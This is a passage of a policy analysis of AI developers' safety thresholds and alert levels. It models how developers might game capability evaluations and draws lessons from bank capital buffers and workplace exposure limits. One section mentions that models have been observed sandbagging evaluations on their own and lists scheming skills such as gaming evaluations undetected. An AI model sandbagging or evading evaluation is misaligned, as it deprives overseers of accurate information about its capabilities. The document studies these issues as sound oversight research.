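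In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a related promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It judged that this added needless complexity because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. Instead, it promised to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Its description of how capabilities develop is reasonable, but the old promise had ensured that the next warning tests would exist before anyone needed them.

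### The "cannot rule out" standard

After October 2024, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each critical level. Under version 2.2 of its policy, the company had to identify the main routes to harm, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the dangerous skill, show that a realistic attacker's effort wouldn't bring the skill out, and forecast how results might change before the next round of testing. It also had to leave headroom in case someone improved the model, or stole and then improved it, in the following months.

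If Anthropic couldn't make this case, it would act as though the model had passed the critical level, applying the stronger safeguards and checking that the model didn't need the level above. Anthropic expected there might be a long period when it could neither show that models were close to a critical level nor rule out the risk.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not determined that the model had reached the CBRN level, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

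This standard removes the separate alert level. All the duties of the critical level take effect once the evidence no longer shows that a model is safe, so the buffer is roughly as wide as the testers' uncertainty. A developer with a precise test can rule out danger until a model is close to the critical level, but one with a crude test loses that ability much earlier. The developer doesn't have to estimate a distance in compute, and it can't use an ambiguous result to justify waiting.

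However, "ruled out" is still a judgement, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made under version 2.2. The standard also gives no time to prepare safeguards. Anthropic could apply it to Opus 4 because the company had already spent many months preparing them.

Google DeepMind uses its own "cannot rule out" category alongside a separate, lower alert threshold, so a model should normally trigger the alert first.

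Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excludes all state-compromised insiders, along with any employee who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that CBRN misuse would more likely come from large numbers of users with a jailbreak than from theft by one of the few employees with such access. The argument is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet.

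### Anthropic's thresholds in 2026

By early 2026, the "cannot rule out" standard was becoming hard to apply to AI research. Version 2.2 had two critical levels for this capability, and a model would reach the lower one if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its developers' work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

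Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which dropped the entry-level threshold. Anthropic has since revised the policy again.

| Version | Critical level for AI research |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Automating an entry-level researcher's work; separately, dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
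| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress in a way that seems likely to accelerate further |

As in the Deep Think case, a threshold disappeared soon after a company found it hard to show that a model was below it. But Version 3.0 was a comprehensive rewrite and must have been in preparation well before 10 February. Anthropic also kept some of the old duty. The lower threshold had required it to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models, and it now addresses those risks under a separate threshold for AI systems with enough access and ability to carry out serious sabotage.

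The July revision narrowed the AI research threshold in a less obvious way, by requiring the overall pace of progress to double. Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example in which compute and methods each improve threefold in a year, for ninefold progress overall. Doubling that rate means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut progress to threefold, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but the threshold isn't met because the overall pace hasn't increased.

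Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may simply continue. That is a fair account of the final danger, but an alert level would be useful at the stage in this example, when models are already doing a great deal of research and progress could jump as soon as the shortage eased.

Anthropic also redrew its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, to track the threat better. The February version covered significant help to threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The current version requires a more capable model, one that can stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists through the whole process of design and deployment. But it lowers the required harm from damage far beyond COVID-19 to damage comparable to it.

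Version 3.4 no longer has any formal alert level. The two-to-eight-hour checkpoint is gone, and so is the rule that Anthropic must act as though a model has crossed a critical level unless it can show otherwise. The AI research threshold now counts as met if Anthropic determines that it is. Anthropic says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties, but it said the same in February and has added none. The closest substitute is the sabotage threshold, which applies as soon as serious sabotage is plausible and at first requires only a fairly simple argument for safety.

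The wider change in the policy partly explains this. Anthropic no longer promises to follow its full safety recommendations regardless of what competitors do, because it believes that if one careful company paused, the most careless developers could set the pace. An alert level gives a company time to prepare for a binding duty at the critical level. If that duty depends on what competitors do, the company has less to prepare for, although the safeguards still take as long to build.

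### OpenAI's Low and Medium levels

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area of risk. In April 2025 the company removed Low and Medium, saying they had played no operational role. METR's December 2025 comparison still lists only High and Critical.

Before OpenAI removed its Medium level, it had rated models as Medium, including its reasoning model o1 for CBRN risks. But it could release a Medium model without the safeguards it required at High, so Medium was not an alert level in the sense used here. Removing it reduced public information more than protection. The public could previously see that a model was getting closer to High when its rating moved from Low to Medium, but models below High now get no grade.

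### The changes compared

In the table, "looser" means that a model can go further, or a developer can do less, before the framework requires a response.

| Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason | Had a model reached the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic drops the sixfold buffer | Looser | Evaluation science can't support a precise figure | No |
| October 2024 | Anthropic turns its autonomy threshold into a checkpoint | Looser | Those abilities don't justify ASL-3 protections | No |
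| March 2025 | Anthropic stops promising to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser | Capabilities don't come in discrete levels | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI removes Low and Medium | Fewer grades, similar duties | They had no operational role | Yes, Medium |
| September 2025 | Google redefines the CBRN critical level | Unclear | Closer calibration to real-world harm | Alert threshold reached; critical level not ruled out at first |
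| September 2025 | Google redefines the cyber critical level | Unclear | Closer calibration to real-world harm | Alert threshold reached |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the entry-level researcher threshold and the checkpoint | Looser | Part of a rewrite based on industry-wide recommendations | Anthropic judged that no model had crossed the threshold, but found this hard to rule out |
| April 2026 | Google allows a response plan to update the alert threshold | Looser | To keep the buffer appropriate | Yes, in cyber |
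| April 2026 | Google adds Tracked Capability Levels | Stricter | To cover significant risks at lower capabilities | Not stated |
| May 2026 | Anthropic redefines its novel-weapons threshold | Mixed | To track the threat better | Not stated |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its AI research threshold | Looser | To capture only the start of runaway self-improvement | Not stated |

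## Whether a second line weakens the incentive to game or moves it

A lower line could weaken the incentive to game the critical level, because a company that has already built some of its safeguards has less to lose by admitting that a model is dangerous. Or it could give the company another line to stay under. A simple numerical model shows when each happens. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

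### The incentive with one line

Suppose a developer loses m² by making a model look m points weaker than it is, and loses 100 if the model crosses the critical level. The m² covers the effort of producing weak results and the risk that somebody notices. It rises faster than m because small distortions are easier to defend. A team can say it ran out of time to try one prompting technique, but it would struggle to explain why it skipped all of them.

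Hiding that a model is past the critical level saves the developer 100 and costs it the square of the number of points hidden. Hiding 3 points costs 9 and hiding 9 points costs 81, so the developer hides the excess in both cases. Hiding 11 points would cost 121, so the developer reports the model's true level. The largest distortion is therefore 10 points, the square root of the cost of crossing the line. If crossing the line cost four times as much, the largest distortion would be twice as large.

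Shifting a score by the first few points may take no effort. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares results on part of RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks described earlier. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, while METR had scored the same model at 0.51. Anthropic scored its next model, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24, so the difference between testers was about ten times the difference between models. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, which may account for some of the gap between testers. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts.

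Both examples show how far ordinary choices can move a score, though neither shows an intent to game, and Google DeepMind's correction made its model look more dangerous. The 2024 paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* calls it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to draw out a model's full capabilities. A developer that wants a low score may only have to leave an ordinary weakness in an evaluation uncorrected, which makes gaming very hard to prove.

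Companies also have leeway in how they interpret results. Stein-Perlman complains that they rarely explain which results would change their minds. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly past its CBRN level and Claude Sonnet 4 as below it, but mostly didn't say what its test thresholds meant or which tests it based the decision on. For an earlier model, Anthropic had said that one biology benchmark was no longer valid for ruling out danger. It didn't repeat this for Claude 4 and reported only that the models were below the benchmark's threshold.

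According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), companies may have an incentive to favor evaluations that look rigorous but are fairly easy to pass. Outside testers may have the same incentive if companies prefer testers whose tests are easier, so hiring one doesn't necessarily make gaming harder.

Developers also have reasons to want high scores, which the model leaves out. They advertise their AI models' coding and research skills, and weak elicitation would hide those skills. Google makes the related point that it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into using its models for AI research than it does itself. This gives some protection against weak elicitation in AI research and perhaps cyber, but much less in biological weapons, where customers aren't looking for higher scores.

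### Notches and bunching

Economists call a line like this a notch, because a tiny step across it causes a sudden jump in burden. Shaviro (2010), discussing work by the economist Joel Slemrod, gives the example of a hypothetical 10% tax on all of a person's income that applies only to people who earn at least $100,000. Someone with an income of $99,999.99 who earns one more cent owes $10,000.

Pakistan's income tax once had notches of this kind. Each bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income, so a small raise into the next bracket could leave someone worse off. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied the records of everyone who filed a personal return there between 2006 and 2008. They found unusually many incomes just below each cutoff, a pattern known as bunching, and unusually few just above it, as expected if people respond to the notches. The self-employed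 bunched more than wage earners, who have less control over the income they report.

The bunching was large even though these taxpayers weren't especially sensitive to tax. Kleven and Waseem estimated that if self-employed people could keep 1% more of each extra rupee, they would raise their taxable income by only 0.1% to 0.3%. The bunching came mostly from the size of the jump in tax. Likewise, a developer doesn't have to be unusually dishonest to game a critical level if enough depends on the result.

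A 2008 reform let wage earners choose a different schedule, in which the rate on additional income rose at certain points but the total bill never jumped. The bunching at the old cutoffs disappeared. The new schedule sometimes produced slight bunching, but it was never statistically significant. This is encouraging for alert levels because it suggests that spreading out a burden can remove much of the gaming instead of just moving it.

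Many people don't respond to small incentives, and some don't respond to large ones. About 90% of wage earners just above a tax cutoff, and 50% to 80% of the self-employed, stayed there even though earning less would have given them more money and more free time. Kleven and Waseem attribute much of this to people misunderstanding the tax or not noticing it, and people who had filed before made the mistake less often. AI developers wrote their own thresholds, so inattention won't protect those thresholds for long, but staff who are reluctant to game them might.

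The Pakistani evidence has another limit as a guide to AI. Bunching was visible because the cutoffs were public and there were many taxpayers. Frontier developers release a few major models a year and often don't publish the score that triggers an alert, so outsiders can't look for a suspicious cluster of scores just below it.

Fox and Goldin, in an abstract that Caron (2019) posted on a tax law blog, point out that lawmakers can often replace a sharp line with a sliding scale, where small changes in circumstances have small legal consequences. That is harder with dangerous AI capabilities. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, argues that a tripwire (his word for a critical level) is only worth having where the protections may be difficult or costly. If they were quick and cheap, developers could adopt them as soon as the risk seemed plausible. On this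 view, critical levels belong where protection is expensive, so the big jump in cost is to be expected.

### Adding an alert level

An alert level set B points below the critical level, where B is the width of the safety buffer, can still impose some of the cost earlier. The total cost stays at 100, and the table assumes the buffer is wide enough for the developer to deal with each line separately.

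| Design | Cost at the alert level | Cost at the critical level | Largest distortion at the alert level | Largest distortion at the critical level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert level | None | 100 | None | 10 |
| Free alert | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Split cost | 25 | 75 | 5 | About 8.7 |
| Everything at the alert level | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Nobody games an alert that puts no burden on the developer, because there is nothing to gain. But such an alert also leaves the incentive to game the critical level unchanged. The developer gets an honest warning and may use the time well, but still loses 100 by admitting that a model has reached the critical level. Google's alert threshold is close to this design, since it places no condition on training or release. Google DeepMind has repeatedly reported that Gemini models passed the cyber threshold, as one would expect when a developer loses little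 by admitting it.

With the split cost, the developer does some of the work at the alert level and has less to do later. It now has a reason to hide models up to 5 points past the alert level, and at the critical level it hides them up to 8.7 points past instead of 10. Moving a quarter of the cost therefore reduces the largest distortion by only 13%. To halve the distortion at the critical level to 5 points, the developer would have to move 75 of the 100 to the alert level, where it would then hide models up to 8.7 points past the threshold.

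If models are spread evenly along the scale, the distortions with one line range from 0 to 10 and average 5 over a stretch of 10 points, for a total of 50. When the burden is split between two lines, the distortions total 12.5 at the alert level and 37.5 at the critical level, which also adds up to 50. The alert level therefore leaves the total amount of gaming unchanged but moves a quarter of it to models that are still below the critical level, where it does less harm.

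That exact balance comes from assuming that the cost of distortion grows with its square. If each point cost a flat 10, the total would fall from 50 to about 31. It would also fall if the developer had to overcome a fixed obstacle before gaming anything, such as a team that would refuse to take part for a small gain. If the obstacle is worth 25, nobody games the alert, and adding an alert level reduces the largest distortion at the critical level from 8.7 to about 7.1. The case that an alert level reduces gaming is therefore strongest if people resist small temptations but give in to large ones, which seems realistic.

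The relief also goes only to developers that respond to the alert. A developer that hides the alert and skips the work still faces the full 100 later. This makes hiding less attractive than the table suggests, because the developer usually postpones the 25 instead of avoiding it. If postponing the work is worth only 5, the developer will hide at most 2.2 points of the model's capability. But in a close race, a few months' delay might be worth nearly the full 25.

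If every requirement takes effect at the alert level, the incentive to game moves there entirely. The developer hides models that score up to 10 points above the alert level and has no reason to distort results at the critical level. Anthropic's 2023 policy was close to this when security for the next level wasn't ready, because an alert would have stopped training. Whether such a design is safe depends on the width of the buffer.

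### How wide the buffer must be to contain the gaming

Suppose the full 100 falls due at the alert level and the buffer is 15 points. Hiding a model saves the developer more than it costs until the model is 10 points past the alert level. The model is then still 5 points below the critical level, so the developer can put the safeguards in place before it gets there. With a buffer of 10 points, the model has already reached the critical level by then. With a buffer of 5, the developer doesn't start on the safeguards until the model is 5 points past the critical level.

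Gaming that moves to the alert level does little harm if the buffer can absorb the largest distortion there on top of everything it normally covers, including growth between tests and the time engineers need. Anthropic's original design had a sixfold buffer and a fourfold testing interval, which left a factor of only 1.5 in the worst case. Staff who understated a model by that much would have used up the remaining margin.

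A narrow buffer fails because a single understatement can keep a model below both lines. If the buffer is 5 points and a model is exactly at the critical level, understating its result by 5 points costs the developer 25 and avoids the full 100. If the cost of 100 is split between the lines, the developer does equally well by admitting the alert and very slightly understating the critical result, so 5 points is the break-even width. With a 3-point buffer, hiding a model at the critical level from both lines costs only 9. Hiding remains the better choice for models up to about 2.7 points past that level, so none of these models triggers a warning.

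Weak elicitation makes this easier, since it lowers the scores at both lines together and nobody has to arrange a second distortion.

Ordinary testing may also use up some of the buffer, even without gaming. If it understates a model's capability by 4 points and the developer can hide another 10, the buffer must be more than 14 points. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, accepts weak elicitation if the buffer is large enough, but warns that the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and unpredictable. It concludes that developers basically have to use the core techniques, such as fine-tuning and tools.

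The cost at stake won't stay at 100 either. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, argues that firms may have strong incentives to evade the rules, especially as they get closer to immensely valuable AI. If the cost at stake rises to 400, the largest distortion doubles to 20 points, and a 15-point buffer is no longer safe. The proposal cites Volkswagen as a warning. The company fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that lowered emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving, and it gave regulators false, technical-sounding explanations until an employee exposed the fraud in 2015. This fraud was far more deliberate than leaving out a prompting technique, but it shows how far a company may go when it must pass a test to sell in a large market.

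### Alerts that decide whether anyone looks further

So far we have assumed that the developer runs every test on every model. Thorough tests are expensive, so it is natural to run them only after a cheap test triggers an alert. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, keeps a model under light rules while it scores below set marks on cheap benchmarks and hasn't had special training on chemical or biological data. If the model reaches any one of the marks, the company must test it thoroughly for dangerous capabilities.

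The cheap test then determines whether the thorough test is run. Even if outside experts run the thorough test and nobody can distort it, the result depends on when they run it. If they test every model, no developer can hide one that is past the critical level. If they test only after an alert, a developer can avoid the thorough test by keeping the model's score on the cheap test below the alert level. With a 5-point buffer and the same m² cost, the developer benefits from doing this for any model up to 5 points past the critical level.

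Gatekeeping also matters when the alert itself carries no penalty. Suppressing the alert can now avoid the full loss of 100, because no one will run the test that would have found the danger. Suppression is also easy to get away with, since there is no bad test result to explain.

METR sets the gate low to guard against this. Its template leaves the marks blank for each company to fill in, but METR instructs companies to set those for hazardous fields significantly below the scores of human experts and leading models. For example, the template lists scores of 79% for human experts and 57.4% for GPT-4o on a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols. Because any one high score opens the gate, a company that wanted to keep it closed would have to hold down its results on all the benchmarks, including general ones that it probably wants to advertise.

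*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* makes a similar case for gatekeeping. Full tests can waste money when a model is far from dangerous, and they can also be uninformative, because scores near zero reveal little about small improvements. A cheap yellow-line test is enough if its threshold is low enough that it is sure to trigger first. The less predictable the relationship between the two tests, the lower that threshold has to be. When a model might be close to dangerous, the developer should have the full tests ready or be prepared to pause until it has run them.

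Karnofsky suggests a way to judge whether an easy-to-run test is good enough. A developer would first describe a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could actually run within a year or so, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Any model able to pass the limit eval must also be able to pass the test that is easier to run. This gives critics a specific claim to dispute, though it can't prevent weak elicitation on the easier-to-run test.

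Google waits for an alert only before its closer assessment of a model. It runs early-warning tests before the first external release of a new frontier model, apart from some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, Google may use lighter versions of its tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below the line. In cyber, its experts review results with or without an alert, so suppressing the alert wouldn't prevent that review.

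### Lines that move and alarms that wear out

Understating a model's score takes more trouble with every point, but moving a line farther may not. Suppose a revision brings the developer 10 units of trouble, in meetings and criticism, however far the line moves. The developer would then game the test when it needs about 3 points or fewer, and move the line when it needs more. Widening the buffer doesn't help, because the developer can move the alert level across the whole buffer with the same amount of trouble.

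How much criticism a developer faces for redrawing a line depends mainly on who can see the change. Outsiders could see Google's redefinition after the Deep Think alert, but an update to an unpublished alert threshold might draw almost no criticism. If a developer can make changes unseen, redrawing is probably a bigger danger than distorted tests. But strong criticism of revisions would also discourage honest corrections. Karnofsky sees today's tripwires as educated guesses that companies should refine as they learn, and a rule that froze them would preserve the bad guesses.

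False alarms are a problem even for an honest developer. Suppose a company does 25 units of work at its first alert, finds that the model wasn't close to dangerous, and halves its effort each time this happens. After three false alarms, it does only about 3 units. That leaves nearly 97 to do at the critical level, where the largest distortion is back up to 9.8 points. The alert now leads to almost no preparation, as a free alert would, even though nobody has gamed it.

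A wide buffer limits the harm when gaming moves to the alert threshold, but it also causes more false alarms. A first response that takes little work reduces both problems, because staff can repeat it often and have little reason to avoid it. The more demanding work can then wait until the better tests show that a model is close to the dangerous level. This only helps if the testers are protected from the same pressure at the next step, which is hard to ensure when they work for the developer.

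### The case for many small steps

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) go further than a single alert level. They propose breaking each dangerous capability down into precursory capabilities, simpler skills without which the dangerous one is impossible. They compare this to a thief, who can't break into a vault without locksmithing skills and can't learn those without good hand-eye coordination. Each skill belongs to a zone on a gradient that leads to the red line. Developers would tell a government AI safety institute when they first find one of these skills in a model, before releasing it.

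In the model, this corresponds to many lines with a small loss at each. If a developer loses 10 at each of ten lines, it would hide about 3 points at any of them, and a team that resists small temptations wouldn't hide anything. The causal links between the skills also make a false report harder to keep up. If a developer has reported that a model can plan and carry out a break-in, it can't plausibly claim that the same model lacks the skills this requires.

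Pistillo and Stix mainly propose sharing information earlier, though, and the expensive safeguards could still be required only at the red line. The temptation to game that line would be almost as strong as before. But an outside institute would have watched earlier models approach it, and might ask questions if progress appeared to stop just short. Such information now often arrives late. Pistillo and Stix note that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish its system card, the report with its safety test results, until August.

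Their own worked example, which traces the skills a model would need for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend), also shows where this method could fail. The skills range from reasoning about itself to gaming evaluations undetected. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers have seen models sandbag on their own, though people often think of sandbagging as something developers do to get better results from outside testers. Distortion by a model puts no burden on the developer and may happen without the developer's knowledge, so the m² that limits a developer's gaming wouldn't limit the model's.

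Another argument that a second line weakens the incentive to game is that a warning changes what a company does long before its models reach the critical level. Karnofsky's earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), describes how a company can forecast when its models will reach a tripwire and plan its hiring and security work around that date. A company has no reason to avoid work it has already finished, which is how the split cost reduces gaming in the model. But Karnofsky also writes that, in the long run, voluntary commitments shouldn't be expected to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

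A lower line could even reduce preparation. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to study a company that makes a general-purpose model and a second company that fine-tunes it. It finds that if a minimum safety standard is set below the level of safety the first company would have chosen without regulation, that company may drop to the minimum. An alert level isn't a minimum safety standard, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But a developer could treat an alert level similarly, as permission to do nothing until a model reaches it. Anthropic began work on its ASL-3 protections well before any model had triggered an alert. Waiting for one would have delayed that work, even though alert levels are meant to bring safeguards forward.

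## Evidence from banking and workplace safety, where warning levels sit below limits

Banks and factories had warning levels long before AI developers did. A bank has to hold some capital above its legal minimum. Under US rules drafted in the 1970s, an employer has to start monitoring workers once their exposure to a chemical reaches half the legal limit. Neither case closely matches AI, but the bank buffers were tested in practice in 2020, and the reasoning behind the workplace figure is public.

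### Bank capital and the buffer above the minimum

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, so it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, requires a bank's highest-quality capital, mainly common shares and retained profits, to equal at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. The danger here is having too little capital, so the warning zone lies above the minimum.

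The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* adds a buffer of 2.5 percentage points to the 4.5% minimum, for a total of 7%. A bank may fall into the buffer when it makes losses and still operate normally. But while it is there, it must keep part of its earnings instead of paying them out as dividends, share buybacks or discretionary bonuses.

| Capital ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep |
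|---|---|
| Above 7% | 0% |
| 6.375% to 7% | 40% |
| 5.75% to 6.375% | 60% |
| 5.125% to 5.75% | 80% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% |

A bank with a ratio of 6% that earns €1 billion, for example, must keep €600 million.

The Committee made the limits gradual because it expected banks to enter the buffer from time to time and didn't want the limits to be so strict that people would see the buffer as "a new minimum capital requirement". It describes the constraints at the top of the range as minimal, but the first step is the largest, raising the share of earnings a bank must retain from 0% to 40%. A bank that already pays out less than 60% of its earnings wouldn't be affected by that step, but one that pays out nearly everything would have to cut its payouts.

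The steps also left it unclear how much a bank slightly above the buffer could pay out. On one reading of the rule, it could pay out only as much as would keep it above the buffer, while a slightly weaker bank already inside could pay out up to 60% of its earnings. The Committee answered that it didn't intend this, and that the limit depends only on a bank's capital ratio before the payment.

### What banks near the buffer did in 2020

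When the pandemic began, supervisors in Europe and the United States encouraged banks to use their buffers and keep lending. But a bank that expects losses can protect its ratio by lending less, because that reduces its risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has capital of 7.3 for every 100 of risk-weighted assets and loses 0.5. Its ratio falls to 6.8%, which is inside the buffer. It can get back to 7% by shrinking those assets by about 3%.

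In *Caution*, a European Central Bank working paper, Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues (2022) studied whether euro-area banks did this. They started with about 30 million loans from a credit register that covers loans of more than €25,000 to firms. They counted a bank as close to the buffer if its ratio was less than 2.6 percentage points above the level where payout limits begin. A quarter of the banks were this close.

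A bank may also lend less because its customers want less credit. To separate the two causes, the researchers compared how different banks' lending to the same firm changed between late 2019 and late 2020. For firms with only one bank, they compared borrowers of similar size in the same industry and area. They also adjusted for loan guarantees, payment holidays and cheap central bank funding.

Banks close to the buffer lent about 3.5% less than other banks. Firms that had depended on these banks couldn't fully replace the credit elsewhere. Compared with other firms, they borrowed about 2.5% less in total and cut their staff by close to 1%. Government-guaranteed loans made up for some of the lost credit.

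These effects are relative, since lending rose by about 12% on average and even the banks near the buffer lent more than before the pandemic. Those near the buffer were already weaker, with lower profits, riskier assets and more bad loans. Couaillier and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with more similar banks, dropping 206 of the 282 in the comparison group, and still found lower lending near the buffer. In the journal version, Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues (2025) report a stronger effect at banks whose customers had large unused credit lines. This is plausible because customers who draw on those lines increase a bank's assets whether or not the bank wants to lend.

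Berrospide, Gupta and Seay, in *The Usability of Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs*, found a larger effect in the United States. The three Federal Reserve economists used confidential data on 16 large banks, with 413,953 quarterly observations of a bank's credit to a firm between early 2018 and September 2020. They split the banks at the median headroom of 2.14 percentage points above the buffer. During the pandemic, loan commitments to small and medium-sized firms grew 10 percentage points a year more slowly at the banks with less headroom. The firms borrowing from those banks were also up to 11% more likely to lose their lending relationship.

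The pattern of cuts suggests that the banks were reducing supply. Banks with little headroom spared their large public clients and cut credit to firms they had dealt with for less than six years. They also cut credit to firms whose credit lines came up for renewal at the height of the pandemic, relative to similar firms whose lines were not yet due. Contracts signed years earlier had fixed the renewal dates, so it is hard to see why these firms would have wanted less credit than the others.

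The size of the US effect is less certain than its direction. Berrospide, Gupta and Seay estimated the additional cut in commitments at 1.4% a quarter in *Un-used Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs* (2021), at 4.9% in a draft of March 2022, and at 10% in the published version (2024). The banks with less headroom were also much larger on average and did more trading and investment banking. With only 16 banks, it is difficult to be sure that headroom explains the whole difference.

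### How a buffer can become the new limit

No US bank entered its buffer during the pandemic, although some banks in other countries did. Berrospide and colleagues conclude that US banks seem to have treated the buffers as "de facto minimum requirements", which the Basel Committee had tried to prevent. A bank that treats 7% as the minimum will keep its own margin above 7%. For most large US banks, this margin is 3 percentage points or less.

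The formal penalty, a limit on payouts, was milder than usual in 2020 because European supervisors had already asked banks to suspend dividends. Couaillier and colleagues suggest that banks still wanted to be free to pay dividends as soon as the request ended. Banks may also have worried that investors and rating agencies would see using the buffer as a sign of weakness, or that supervisors would examine them more closely and give them too little time to rebuild it.

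There is some evidence against part of this explanation. Berrospide and colleagues cite a 2021 study of European banks by Schmitz and others, which found no sign that payout restrictions raised banks' overall funding costs. They also cite an International Monetary Fund analysis of 72 large banks, which found that only banks that made up 5% of the group's market value would have gained enough from extra lending to justify rebuilding the buffer later. By that analysis, banks may have avoided using their buffers because the gains were too small, even without any stigma.

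In the previous section's model, nobody games an alert if triggering it does them no harm. The banks' behaviour suggests that triggering an alert can hurt a firm even when the people who wrote the rule tried to keep the harm small. An AI developer could face similar harm if an alert worried its customers or drew regulators' attention.

Banks' reluctance to enter the buffer made them safer in normal times. US banks went into the pandemic with nearly twice as much capital as in 2008, and Berrospide and colleagues credit the buffers with part of that increase. But the same reluctance made the buffer of little use in a downturn.

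### Real changes and flattering figures

Banks that lend less actually raise their capital ratios. Neither lending study tested whether banks near a threshold also made their capital look better than it was, which would be closer to gaming an AI test.

Since the early 1990s, the US system of prompt corrective action has required supervisors to take tougher measures as a bank's capital falls through a series of thresholds. The measures start with limits on growth and a plan to restore capital, and end with closing the bank. Reported capital depends partly on when a bank admits that a loan has gone bad, so a bank just above a threshold has a motive to delay and some freedom to do so. The lending studies can't show how often banks delay, because they measure credit to firms, not the accuracy of banks' accounts.

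An AI developer can stay below an alert level by training a less capable model, which reduces the danger, or by testing the model badly, which leaves the danger unchanged and removes the warning. The evidence from 2020 shows that firms will give up business to stay clear of a warning line, which supports the idea that such lines affect behaviour. It doesn't show that firms will falsify their measurements to do so. But training a weaker model would be much more expensive for an AI developer than skipping part of a test, so it may be more tempted than the banks were to distort its measurements.

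### The action level in workplace safety

In the mid-1970s, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its research counterpart, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), were drafting detailed standards for about 400 chemicals. The proposed rules set an "action level" at half the legal exposure limit. At that level, an employer would have to start measuring exposure regularly, train workers and, for some substances, arrange medical checks. The agencies preferred this to monitoring every worker because they thought it would protect workers adequately with the least burden on employers.

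Leidel, Busch and Crouse (1975), in *Exposure Measurement Action Level and Occupational Environmental Variability*, reprint the proposed rules for 2-butanone, an industrial solvent.

| Worker's measured exposure | What the employer has to do |
|---|---|
| Below the action level | May stop measuring that worker after two such results in a row, at least a week apart |
| Between the action level and the limit | Measure at least every two months |
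| Above the limit | Measure every month, introduce controls and notify the worker in writing within five days |

Even without a high reading, an employer had to judge whether anyone might be exposed at the action level, record that judgement in writing, and repeat it whenever a change in production could raise exposure. If exposure at that level was possible, the employer had to measure the exposure of the workers it believed to be most exposed. If any of them was at the action level, it had to identify everyone else who might be and measure their exposure too.

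The rules counted exposure as if the worker wore no respirator, much as AI frameworks define a critical level by what a model could do without added safeguards. They also required more accurate methods at higher exposures. Below the action level, 95% of measurements had to be within 50% of the true value. The margin was 35% between the action level and the limit, and 25% above the limit. An employer could therefore use a cheap, rough method as long as measured exposure stayed below the action level.

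### The statistical reason for one half

The figure of one half comes from a probability calculation. An employer usually measures a worker's exposure on one day and must infer exposure on all the others. In *Occupational Exposure Sampling Strategy Manual*, Leidel, Busch and Lynch (1977) wanted employers to have 95% confidence that exposure exceeded the limit on no more than 5% of days.

How far below the limit a single reading has to be depends on how much exposure varies from day to day. The manual measures this variation with the geometric standard deviation (GSD). If the GSD is 1.5, exposure on about two-thirds of days is within a factor of 1.5 of a typical day's level. A GSD of 1 means exposure is the same every day.

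The employer may happen to measure on an unusually clean day. One day in twenty is cleaner than the typical day by a factor of at least GSD^1.645. The dirtiest day in twenty is worse than the typical day by at least the same factor. The gap between the action level and the limit has to cover both, so, leaving out the small error in the measurement itself:

action level = limit ÷ GSD^3.29

The calculation applies 1.645 twice, the same one-sided 95% value that set the margin for noisy test scores earlier. With a geometric standard deviation (GSD) of 1.22, the limit is 1.92 times the action level. Measurement error raises that factor to about 2, so the action level is half the limit.

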